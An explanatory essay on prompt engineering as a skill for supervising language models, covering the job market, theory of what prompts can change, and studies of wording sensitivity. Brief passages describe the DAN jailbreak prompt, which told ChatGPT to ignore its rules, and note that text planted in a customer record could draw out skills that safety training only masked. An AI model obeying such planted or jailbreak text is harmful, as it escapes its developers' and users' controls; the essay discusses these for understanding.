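# Prompt engineering as a skill for supervising language models: what it teaches, how far it transfers, and where it stops

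## What is prompt engineering, and which part of supervision does it cover?

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing, testing and revising prompts, the text people use to tell a language model what to do. A prompt can be one question in a chat window or many pages of standing instructions that a company writes for its customer-service assistant. The prompter changes only what goes into the model, not the model itself.

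Most people can direct an AI system only through prompts, so getting good at prompting might also make them good at supervising. Supervision involves four things: saying what you want, handing over the work, checking what comes back, and correcting or stopping the work. Prompting is clearly practice in the first. Whether it is also practice in the other three depends on what prompt engineers actually do.

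### What a model does with a prompt

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers used in this computation, and they stay fixed while people use the model. A prompt therefore changes only the model's input.

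In a chat product, the developer and the user each write part of that text. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages and should govern the whole conversation. A bank's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only the bank's own accounts and to give no investment advice. The model then continues the combined text.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is one of the oldest prompt engineering techniques. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and showed that it could take on a new task from the prompt alone. Until then, developers had mostly relied on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. Brown and colleagues instead gave GPT-3 a few solved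 cases, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. For example, a prompt could contain English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence on its own. They called this "few-shot" prompting, and used "zero-shot" for an instruction with no examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, so the examples helped but most of the score did not depend on them.

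In the same paper, Brown and colleagues gave an early warning that instructions can be ambiguous, even to a person. A request for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" leaves it unclear what format the table should have or what belongs in it. An example shows both without anyone having to spell them out.

A second technique is to ask the model to reason in steps. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook since updated, describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples show the intermediate reasoning as well as the answer. It adds that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could get models of the time to reason this way with no examples. This makes sense because whatever the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so a half-finished calculation is available to the next step.

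GPT-3 was built to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains such a model further on instructions and good responses to them, altering its weights so that it tends to carry out an instruction instead of continuing it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on people's judgements of its outputs. Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt about 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Within two years of few-shot prompting's debut, training had replaced a good part of the work of careful prompting.

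Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The model writes a request to run code or open a file. A surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hours. By the fiftieth step, the user's words may be a tiny part of what the model is reading.

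### The job that became a skill

Prompt engineering became a job title in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In March, Thier's *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000* (2023) reported that Anthropic was looking for a "prompt engineer & librarian" at $175,000 to $335,000 a year. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times, in *$335,000 pay offered for ‘AI whisperer’ jobs in red-hot market* (2023), interviewed Albert Phelps, a history graduate who already did this work at a consultancy owned by Accenture. He said a typical day involved five prompts and about fifty exchanges with ChatGPT. Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, told the newspaper that he "wouldn't be so sure that it will continue for a long time". In August, CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023) reported that the World Economic Forum had named prompt engineering the top new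 job of the year in May, but the article already called the skill old news.

By 2025 the press had declared the prompt engineering job dead. *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* (Fore, 2025) reported that searches for such roles on the jobs site Indeed had peaked in April 2023. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* cited a Microsoft survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, in which prompt engineer ranked second from bottom among the new roles their companies were considering. The evidence in this coverage is weaker than it looks, because Fore and TechSpot both rely on one Indeed economist, Allison Shrivastava, and searches measure job-seekers' interest, not the number of vacancies.

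The best count comes from *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025), which collected LinkedIn advertisements from 60 countries on 7 April 2025. Of 20,662 advertisements for prompt engineers and four established data and AI roles, 72 were for prompt engineers, less than half a percent. The paper concludes that prompt engineering is a skill useful in many professions and not a profession of its own. That seems right, though the paper's tables also show how early it was for the skill. Employers mentioned prompt engineering only 285 times in the more than 20,000 advertisements for the other four roles, about six times the total in the 72 advertisements for prompt engineers.

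*Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "That seems right" came out garbled. It should read: "The counts in their tables fit that conclusion only loosely: employers mentioned prompt engineering 285 times in the advertisements for the four other roles, about six times as often as in those for prompt engineers, but there were more than 20,000 of those advertisements."*

Other figures suggest that the job is growing. Autodesk (2025), which makes design software, put "Prompt Engineer" among the fastest-growing AI titles in American design and manufacturing jobs, up 135.8%. The job could still be rare, since a rise from 20 advertisements to 47 would be growth of about that size. The figure is also uncertain, because Autodesk's *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) gives 95.5% for the same title and year. Prompt engineers are absent from the new top ten in the Autodesk (2026) announcement.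 Some of the work may now have a different title. Vu and Oppenlaender excluded "AI engineer" from their comparison because it arguably overlaps with prompt engineering, and Johnson (2026) reported that "AI engineer" topped LinkedIn's list of fast-growing roles by January 2026.

In September 2025 Anthropic described "context engineering" as the successor to prompt engineering. It means choosing everything the model sees at each step, including documents, tool results and notes from earlier work. Much of this context now sits in reusable files that an agent reads whenever it starts on a project. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found 2,303 such files in 1,925 software projects that already used coding agents.

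More instructions do not always help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested context files with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on three projects, and found that the files could change an agent's behaviour but never turned a near miss into a success. The paper leaves open whether a file would help if it held a fact the agent could not work out. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had cut over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its own coding tests.

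### Three skills under one name

Prompt engineering combines three distinct skills. Finding effective wording means knowing which phrasing, order or layout gets better results from a particular model. Stating requirements means saying what the output must do or contain, in terms that someone could check. Testing outputs means running a prompt on a range of cases, comparing the results with what one wanted, and revising the prompt.

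*In defense of prompt engineering* (Willison, 2023) gives a good example of wording prompts without testing them. Users passed around a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now") to get ChatGPT to ignore its rules. Early versions told the chatbot that it had 35 tokens and would lose some each time it refused. Willison thought the token penalty was very likely useless, since language models count badly, and later versions seem to have dropped it. People had seen the whole prompt work and assumed that every part helped. Willison recommends experimenting, keeping notes, and finding out which parts matter.

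Stating requirements takes knowledge of the subject, which two hours of prompting lessons will not supply. O'Reilly's *Prompting Isn't The Most Important Skill* points out that anyone who writes a step-by-step example must first know how to solve the problem, and must then judge whether the answer is correct. The three skills may also stay useful for different lengths of time. Software can already search for better wording, for example, but someone has to tell it what counts as better.

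### Cleaning up a customer database

Suppose the manager of a shop tells an agent: "Clean up the customer database. Merge the duplicates and remove inactive customers."

This prompt leaves out much of what she wants. Two J. Smiths at one address may be father and daughter. Someone who has bought nothing for three years may still owe money. A better prompt would tell the agent to merge records only when the email address and date of birth both match, to mark inactive customers instead of deleting them, and to leave alone any account with an unpaid invoice. Writing it depends much more on knowing her customers than on clever phrasing.

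Most of the handover happens outside the prompt. Someone has to give the agent a login, which may let it read the records, change a copy, or delete from the live database. The manager can write the instruction "work only on the copy", but a login that opens only the copy restricts the agent whether or not it follows that instruction.

Then the agent reports that it has merged 3,100 duplicates. To check, the manager could compare fifty random merges with the original records, or see whether the total of unpaid invoices has changed. She can make this easier by asking for a log of every merge in her prompt, but somebody still has to compare the log with the database, since the agent wrote the log too. Experience of testing prompts should partly help her here, but a tester usually picks cases whose right answers she knows, while the manager has to check a single finished job without knowing the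 right answers.

If the sample turns up bad merges, she can ask the agent to repair them, which is more prompting. But stopping a run halfway requires a working stop control, and restoring last night's data requires a backup that someone made beforehand. Prompting therefore covers nearly all of the work of saying what she wants, some of the checking and correcting, and very little of the handing over.

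This leaves three questions. Does practice in prompting teach people tricks of phrasing, or the habit of stating requirements and testing outputs against them? How much of what they learn transfers when a new model replaces the old one, or when an agent with login access replaces a chatbot? And will prompting last as a way of controlling AI systems?

On the last of these, Fore quotes a 2022 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "I don’t think we’ll be doing prompt engineering in five years". A few months later, Willison expected the skill to deepen for many years. They may disagree less than it seems. Altman thought people would tell the computer what they wanted in ordinary language, and it would do it. People would no longer need to search for effective wording, but they would still have to say what they want, and the computer would still have to do that and nothing else.

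## What can a prompt change in a model, and what can it not?

With the weights fixed, a prompt can only change how likely the model is to give each possible answer. The probability of an answer given a prompt, written p(output | prompt), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Chat products usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

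This leaves open why some prompts, such as a handful of solved examples, shift the probabilities so much.

### Working out which task is meant

The best-known explanation is that the model infers the intended task from the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography early will predict the rest better. Training therefore rewards a model for inferring the type of document. In their example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

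On this account, p(output | prompt) is a weighted average of the output's probability under each task. Each task's weight is the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, this weight is the task's prior probability, which reflects how common the task was in training, multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that task, then rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a model can do only two things with a customer's message. It can answer it, which has a prior weight of 0.9, or translate it into French, which has a prior weight of 0.1. The prompt contains three English sentences with their French versions, followed by a new message. If each pair is three times as likely under translation as under answering, the three pairs together are 27 times as likely. Translation's weight rises to (0.1 × 27) / (0.1 × 27 + 0.9) = 0.75, so the model still answers the message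 one time in four. One pair would have given translation a weight of 0.25, two pairs 0.5 and four pairs 0.9.

A task with a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever examples the prompt contains, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. But if a task starts at one in a million, thirteen examples that are each three times as likely under it as under the alternatives will raise it past even odds.

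Xie and colleagues proved, under several assumptions, that with enough examples in the prompt the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. The model must reproduce its training distribution exactly, and the training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators driven by a chain of hidden states. The task in the prompt must be among those behind the training text. Each example must also reveal more about the task than its odd format obscures, since few real documents jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". When they trained small models on artificial text of this kind, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger models also beat smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory does not cover.

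Researchers disagree about whether large language models behave this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they break a rule that binds every Bayesian learner: when the order of the data carries no information, the learner's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation. In the Google DeepMind paper *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues accept that limited data and imperfect training can keep real models from the Bayesian ideal, though they expect better models to come closer to it. It seems safest to treat the Bayesian account as an approximation that helps predict which prompts can work.

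Genewein and colleagues tested its predictions on networks small enough to compare with the exact Bayesian answer. They trained the networks on flips of coins with every possible bias. They then searched for a prefix, a short sequence placed before the flips, that would make a network predict one particular coin, which comes up heads 20% of the time. In theory, a long enough run of ordinary flips does this, but no run of six flips did. This is because, after one head in six flips, the ideal predictor puts the chance of heads at 2 in 8, or 25%, and keeps revising that figure with every new flip. A six-step prefix worked only when they replaced heads and tails with freely chosen lists of numbers, which researchers call a soft prompt. Users can't type a soft prompt into a chat window because its numbers don't correspond to any token.

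In another test, the network had to predict flips of a coin whose chance of heads was either 20% or 80%. Both coins had been among the training coins, but no prefix of either kind made the network predict as well as the ideal predictor, while retraining the weights could. Any run of flips points towards a single bias, so it cannot make the network treat both 20% and 80% as likely. At least in a network this simple, then, some combinations of familiar tasks can't be produced by any prompt.

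### Existing skills and new ones

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives a similar limit from the transformer, the design behind mainstream language models. In a transformer's attention layers, each token draws information from other tokens in proportions that add up to 1. A prompt placed before a text takes up some of that attention. If a token gave 60% of its attention to "invoice" and 40% to "date", and the prompt takes half, the shares fall to 30% and 20%. The ratio is still three to two, and no prompt can change it in the first layer. That layer's output becomes a blend of what it would have been without the prompt and a contribution from the prompt. In later layers a prompt can shift the ratio, but less freely than retraining can.

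A tiny transformer trained to sort digits into ascending order did so correctly 91% of the time. Retraining all its weights on descending order brought it to 85% on the new task. With its original weights frozen and only a prefix added, it scored 0% on descending order. Another small model had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), but nothing in its input indicated which one to perform, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix for the right task raised that to between 90% and 98%.

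Prompts can also combine skills. Petrov and colleagues trained a deeper model on the same four tasks, then tested it on a task it had never seen, sorting a list and adding one to every digit. With a prefix, its accuracy was 93%. On another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred, its accuracy with a prefix was 1%. Light retraining of a small model, with no more adjustable numbers than the prefix had, reached 92% on that counting task, so the prefix's size alone does not explain its failure.

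Petrov and colleagues used prefixes that were soft prompts inserted at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix of this kind, so text must fail wherever the best prefix does. But while it is easy to tell which tasks are new to a model that can only sort and add, Genewein and colleagues point out that this is hard for a frontier model, whose training covers an enormous and largely unknown range of tasks. A cipher invented this morning is new as a whole, yet a model could follow an explanation of it by combining steps it already knows. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that transformers have even imitated the Bayesian predictor on classes of function absent from their training. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their limits apply to large models. In the 2023 abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they described prefixes as "strictly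 less expressive" than full retraining, but in the 2024 revision they changed "strictly" to "potentially".

### What some prompt could do, and what a person can find

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a short prompt could make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They placed prompts of up to ten tokens in front of Wikipedia snippets 8 to 32 tokens long. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, they found a prompt that worked at least 97% of the time. When it was one of the 75 tokens the model already rated most likely, they found one at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, they succeeded for 46% of them with Falcon-7b, one of the three models tested. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

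These figures are lower bounds, because software searched for the prompts and a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only a single output token, from 2023 models that always chose their most likely token. Bhargava and colleagues proved one upper limit, for a single attention layer. The existing text can shift the layer's output too far from the target for any prompt of a given length to correct, and the shift that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

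A counting argument by Petrov and colleagues shows that being able to steer one token is far from being able to determine a pattern of behaviour. If the vocabulary has ten tokens, and the prompt, the user's message and the reply are one token each, there are ten billion ways to assign a reply to each of the ten possible messages. The ten possible prompts can select at most ten of these assignments.

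Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that a single fixed transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. This need not contradict the limits described above, because they designed the transformer for the purpose. It interprets prompts written as programs in a small language, with instructions such as "move one cell left" or "write 1". It writes out each step of the computation and can take as many steps as the program needs. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens. Training plays no part in the proof, so it leaves open whether any model that people actually use can do the same.

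*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions without training. Hsu and Lai calculate a separate soft prompt for each function, so the numbers in the prompt take the place of training. Text prompts are much more limited. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted with text to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length is limited to a fixed power of the answers' length. Yu, Liu and colleagues explain that this is compatible with the result of Qiu and colleagues, who used a purpose-built transformer.

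Even when a suitable prompt exists, it can be hard to find. Falcon-7b has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which makes more than 10^48 possible prompts of ten tokens. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a good enough prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses transformers built to make the search hard, so everyday prompts may be far easier to find. Ordinary instructions often work at the first attempt because instruction tuning has trained models to respond to them. Most other possible prompts have had no such training, and a person would have no reason to try them.

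A prompt that works on every case someone tries can still fail on the next one. According to Yu and colleagues, the number of test cases needed to rule this out grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, a 100-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs nearly 890,000 cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the success rate in the test is within ten percentage points of the true one. The number is large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including one that a search has fitted to the test cases themselves. Someone who settles on a prompt first and then tries it on fresh cases needs only about 185, by a standard statistical bound, so it helps to keep some cases back while revising a prompt.

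Yu and colleagues also proved that a prompt much shorter than the answer has less and less effect on the answer's later parts, and that a prompt far longer than the answer can leave the question with little influence. An agent that works for hours from one paragraph of instructions resembles the first case, but only loosely. Their theorem compares predictions with and without the prompt after the same opening text, so it leaves out the prompt's influence on that text. It also applies only beyond some length that depends on the model.

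### Whether models read instructions as people do

If a prompt works as evidence about the task, it may not affect a model the way an instruction affects a person. Xie and colleagues found that both the questions and the answers in a set of examples help identify the task, so examples with some wrong answers could still point a model to the right task. A person would be more likely to ask about the mistakes. Petrov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Kossen and colleagues that examples in a prompt could not overcome skills from pretraining. In other early work, including papers by Webson and Pavlick (2022) and by Min and colleagues (2022), predictions varied with the format of the prompt, the words used for the answers, and the choice and order of examples.

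Newer work suggests that models do respond to what a prompt means. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, kept the questions fixed and changed only the framing. In one task, models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, while the prompt drew attention to support, conflict or missing information. In three small models, changes of framing in this and two other tasks shifted the judgements, the evidence the models picked out, and how well the two matched. The meaning of an instruction therefore matters, but this sensitivity is also a weakness, because a careful human reader should reach the same verdict on the same two sentences whichever possibility the instructions mention first. The next section covers the separate problem of changes in wording that leave the meaning alone.

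Training also affects how strongly a model relies on its prompt. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that a small model attended more to supplied documents after fine-tuning on questions accompanied by eight relevant documents. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) describes studies with the opposite effect, in which fine-tuning a model to do a task without examples made it worse at learning from examples in its prompt. The same prompt can therefore have much more influence on one model than on another of the same size.

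A prompt selects among dispositions the model acquired in training. The shop manager's rule about merging records works because training gave the agent both the skill of comparing two fields and a tendency to follow instructions. If training also gave it a tendency to merge records that merely look alike, her rule makes careful merging more likely but doesn't remove that tendency from the weights. If the rule holds in 99% of cases and the agent makes 3,100 merges, about 31 will be careless.

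A supervisor cannot use a prompt to give an agent a skill it lacks or to remove an unwanted one. Petrov and colleagues conclude this from the success of prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, which suggests to them that the training had masked the unwanted skills without removing them. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent, for instance through the notes field of a customer record, can also try to bring those skills out.

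## How much does the wording of a prompt matter?

The shop manager could tell her agent to "leave alone any account with an unpaid invoice" or to "not touch accounts that still owe money", and she would expect the same result. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. If it is high, her results depend partly on which wording she happens to use.

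### Measuring sensitivity

Suppose a company tests two models on the same 100 questions, using five wordings of one instruction. The table shows how many questions each model gets right.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 70 | 71 | 74 | 78 | 71 |
| Model B | 69 | 70 | 71 | 72 | 73 | 71 |

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the spread, the best score minus the worst. It is 16 points for A and 4 for B. The spread depends on only two of the wordings, so researchers also use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is 28 for A and 2 for B. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 5.3 points for A and 1.4 for B.

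The company would have concluded that B was seven points better if it had tried only wording 1, and that A was five points better if it had tried only wording 5.

A third measure is consistency on single items, or how often a model gives the same answer to the same question under different prompt wordings. Average scores can hide inconsistency. If a model scores 71 out of 100 with each of two wordings, it might get the same 71 questions right both times, or it might get only 42 right both times and a different 29 right with each wording.

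*POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, claims that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar scores. A supervisor has good reason to do so if her staff write their own prompts or she has no test questions, because she can't tell whether a given prompt is more like wording 1 or wording 5. B's worst result is 69, and A's is 62. A could still be the better choice if she can test several wordings, confirm the best one on fresh cases, keep it fixed, and test again whenever the model changes.

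### Early findings

In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that changing only the order of the worked examples in a prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best order for one model often did not suit another.

Sclar and colleagues (2024) developed FormatSpread, which varies only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing. According to Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, they found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning. Most gaps were presumably much smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions instead. Across 6.5 million test instances, 20 models and 39 tasks, the choice of paraphrase changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

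Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh also cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard deviation of scores across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model (15.6 points) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (13.3 points). The larger version scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and about 45 points more with its best.

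### Characters, synonyms and sentence structure

Su and colleagues gave models prompts with worked examples before the question, and changed only the single character that separated the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to mathematics, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the models in first place. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one but was no less sensitive to the choice of separator. On a test of common sense, its gap was 40 points, compared with 29.1 for the smaller model. Telling the model which separator the prompt used helped, raising Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

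GPT-4o had the largest gap, from 78.59% with "@" to 32.97% with "?", but this gap exaggerates how much its scores usually varied. It averaged 69.30% over all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, and by those figures the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Most separators worked fine, and a prompter would have to test the question mark to discover how badly it did.

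Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on material that a language model had reworded, either by replacing words with synonyms or by keeping the words and rearranging the sentences, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points and rearrangement by 1.64. GPT-5-mini, for instance, fell from 80.0% to 70.7% with synonyms but only to 78.2% with rearranged sentences. The effect was smaller on open-ended questions about clinical cases, which an automatic evaluator marked out of 50. With synonyms, 19 of the 23 models lost less than two points on these questions.

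However, some of the synonyms changed the meaning. The answer to one MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The reworded version changed this to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a psychology student hesitate too. Kostić and colleagues had told the rewriting model to preserve technical terms, but it did not always do so. The 7.72-point drop is therefore probably larger than rewording alone would cause.

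Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports the opposite pattern after testing GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several models trained on medical text with reworded medical questions. Alkaeed concludes that the models mostly handled synonyms, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one illustration, a model diagnosed a 72-year-old smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and kept that diagnosis when the words changed, but switched to pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) when the structure changed. This evidence is weaker than the 23-model comparison because the models are older and some substitutions are doubtful. One replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

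### How much of it comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores what it would write. Others use a program that looks for the answer in only one form, so it might mark "twelve" wrong because the answer key has "12".

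The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 wordings each, and used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent across wordings, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions, scores were steady without a judge.

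This is good evidence that rewording has little effect on a model's average score on such tests, but it matters more for single questions. Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The answer was right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12 for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. Random sampling is unlikely to explain this, because the models always chose their most likely token. Hua and colleagues treat these rates as a sign of stability, but someone who asks a question once would have reason to worry, because on more than a quarter of the questions, the choice among 12 ordinary wordings decided whether the answer was right.

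Other results suggest that scoring explains part of the effect. On SQuAD, a reading test, synonyms lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 5.1 points when Kostić and colleagues required an exact match, 3.5 when they gave credit for overlapping words, and 1.9 when they scored similarity of meaning. These scales are not strictly comparable, but most of the other models show the same pattern. For the same reason, GPT-4o's large drop after the question-mark change would be worth rechecking with a judge.

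*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) tested ten models that handle images as well as text. For some of them, accuracy varied by up to 15% across prompts. A hand check of two of the models found that the scoring program had read over 99% of their answers as a person would, so scoring errors explain little of the variation for those two. But several of the 61 kinds of prompt changed the task itself, including one that told the model to act as a careless student.

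A model used as a judge can also be sensitive to how its own prompt is worded. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models judge 880 items, each under two wordings of the same request. In one pair, one wording asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also repeated each request word for word to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself, and subtracted that from the effect of rewording. When judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, rewording lowered their agreement by an average of 18 percentage points. For true-or-false verdicts, the loss was 5.7 points. The losses were smaller still when judges chose the better of two answers or the more relevant of two passages, and neither clearly exceeded a two-point threshold once the analysis allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

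*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found something similar in a test of only ten questions. When given an equivalent prompt, GPT-4o-mini preferred a different answer on two questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on three. None of this refutes Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare a reply with the correct answer, and whose results barely changed when they tried a second judge. Sensitivity to wording is a bigger problem for anyone who asks a model to mark work that has no answer key.

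### Are newer models less sensitive?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They changed the prompts in four ways, and 99.8% of a checked sample still contained everything needed to answer the question. The table shows how many points some of the models lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

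| Model | Typos, odd spacing, missing words | Symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two commercial models were much steadier than the Llamas when symbols or blank lines surrounded the prompt, but did about as badly as the Llamas with typos and missing words. GPT-5 lost more than the small Llama when prompts were paraphrased, though it ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made some questions easier by standardizing the language. Asking Claude to reason in steps made it more accurate, but its average loss from three of the most harmful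 word-level changes fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

They also separated the effect of rewording from the difficulty of the questions. Score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance of these scores is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Suppose a model gets one question right under every wording and another right under half of them. The questions' success rates are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance across wordings is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, an average of 0.125. Rewording therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 0.1875.

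Rewording accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open models, and for more than a quarter of a smaller total for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because each test ran only once and any random variation counts as an effect of rewording. The shares can also rise as models improve, because once a model answers nearly every question correctly, differences in difficulty produce little variance and occasional errors on odd wordings make up more of what remains.

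Bellibatlu and colleagues included some models from 2026 in their tests. In the true-or-false test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict under both wordings 96.0% of the time, against 99.0% when the request was repeated unchanged. The figures were 97.6% and 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 88.4% and 99.8% for Llama 3 8B, a much older model. On the 1-to-5 ratings, though, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rating across wordings only 73.6% of the time, against 91.6% on repetition. Gemini 3.7 Flash was more consistent across wordings, at 84.0%, against 90.2% on repetition.

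The best recent models therefore seem less sensitive to wording when a question has a definite answer and the prompt is cleanly written. Messy text still affects them, and some are still sensitive to wording when the answer is a matter of degree. A manager who wants a model to rate 200 job applications from 1 to 5 should use the same wording for all of them.

All these tests involve short answers, so they show little about how rewording affects an agent that works for hours. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey, argues that later models no longer need carefully built examples but may still be sensitive to the requested output format, the order of turns in a conversation, or the tools available.

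### Why rewording can change an answer

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation. Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, h. Two wordings give two lists, and Δh is the difference between them. The logarithm of the probability of the right answer is a smooth function of h, so a first-order Taylor expansion gives its approximate change when Δh is small:

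change in log probability ≈ gradient · Δh

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes with each number in h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change can't exceed the length of the gradient multiplied by the length of Δh. A rewording is therefore sure to be harmless if either length is small enough to keep this product close to zero. If the gradient had length 0.01 but Δh had length 70, the log probability could fall by 0.7, enough to halve the probability of the right answer.

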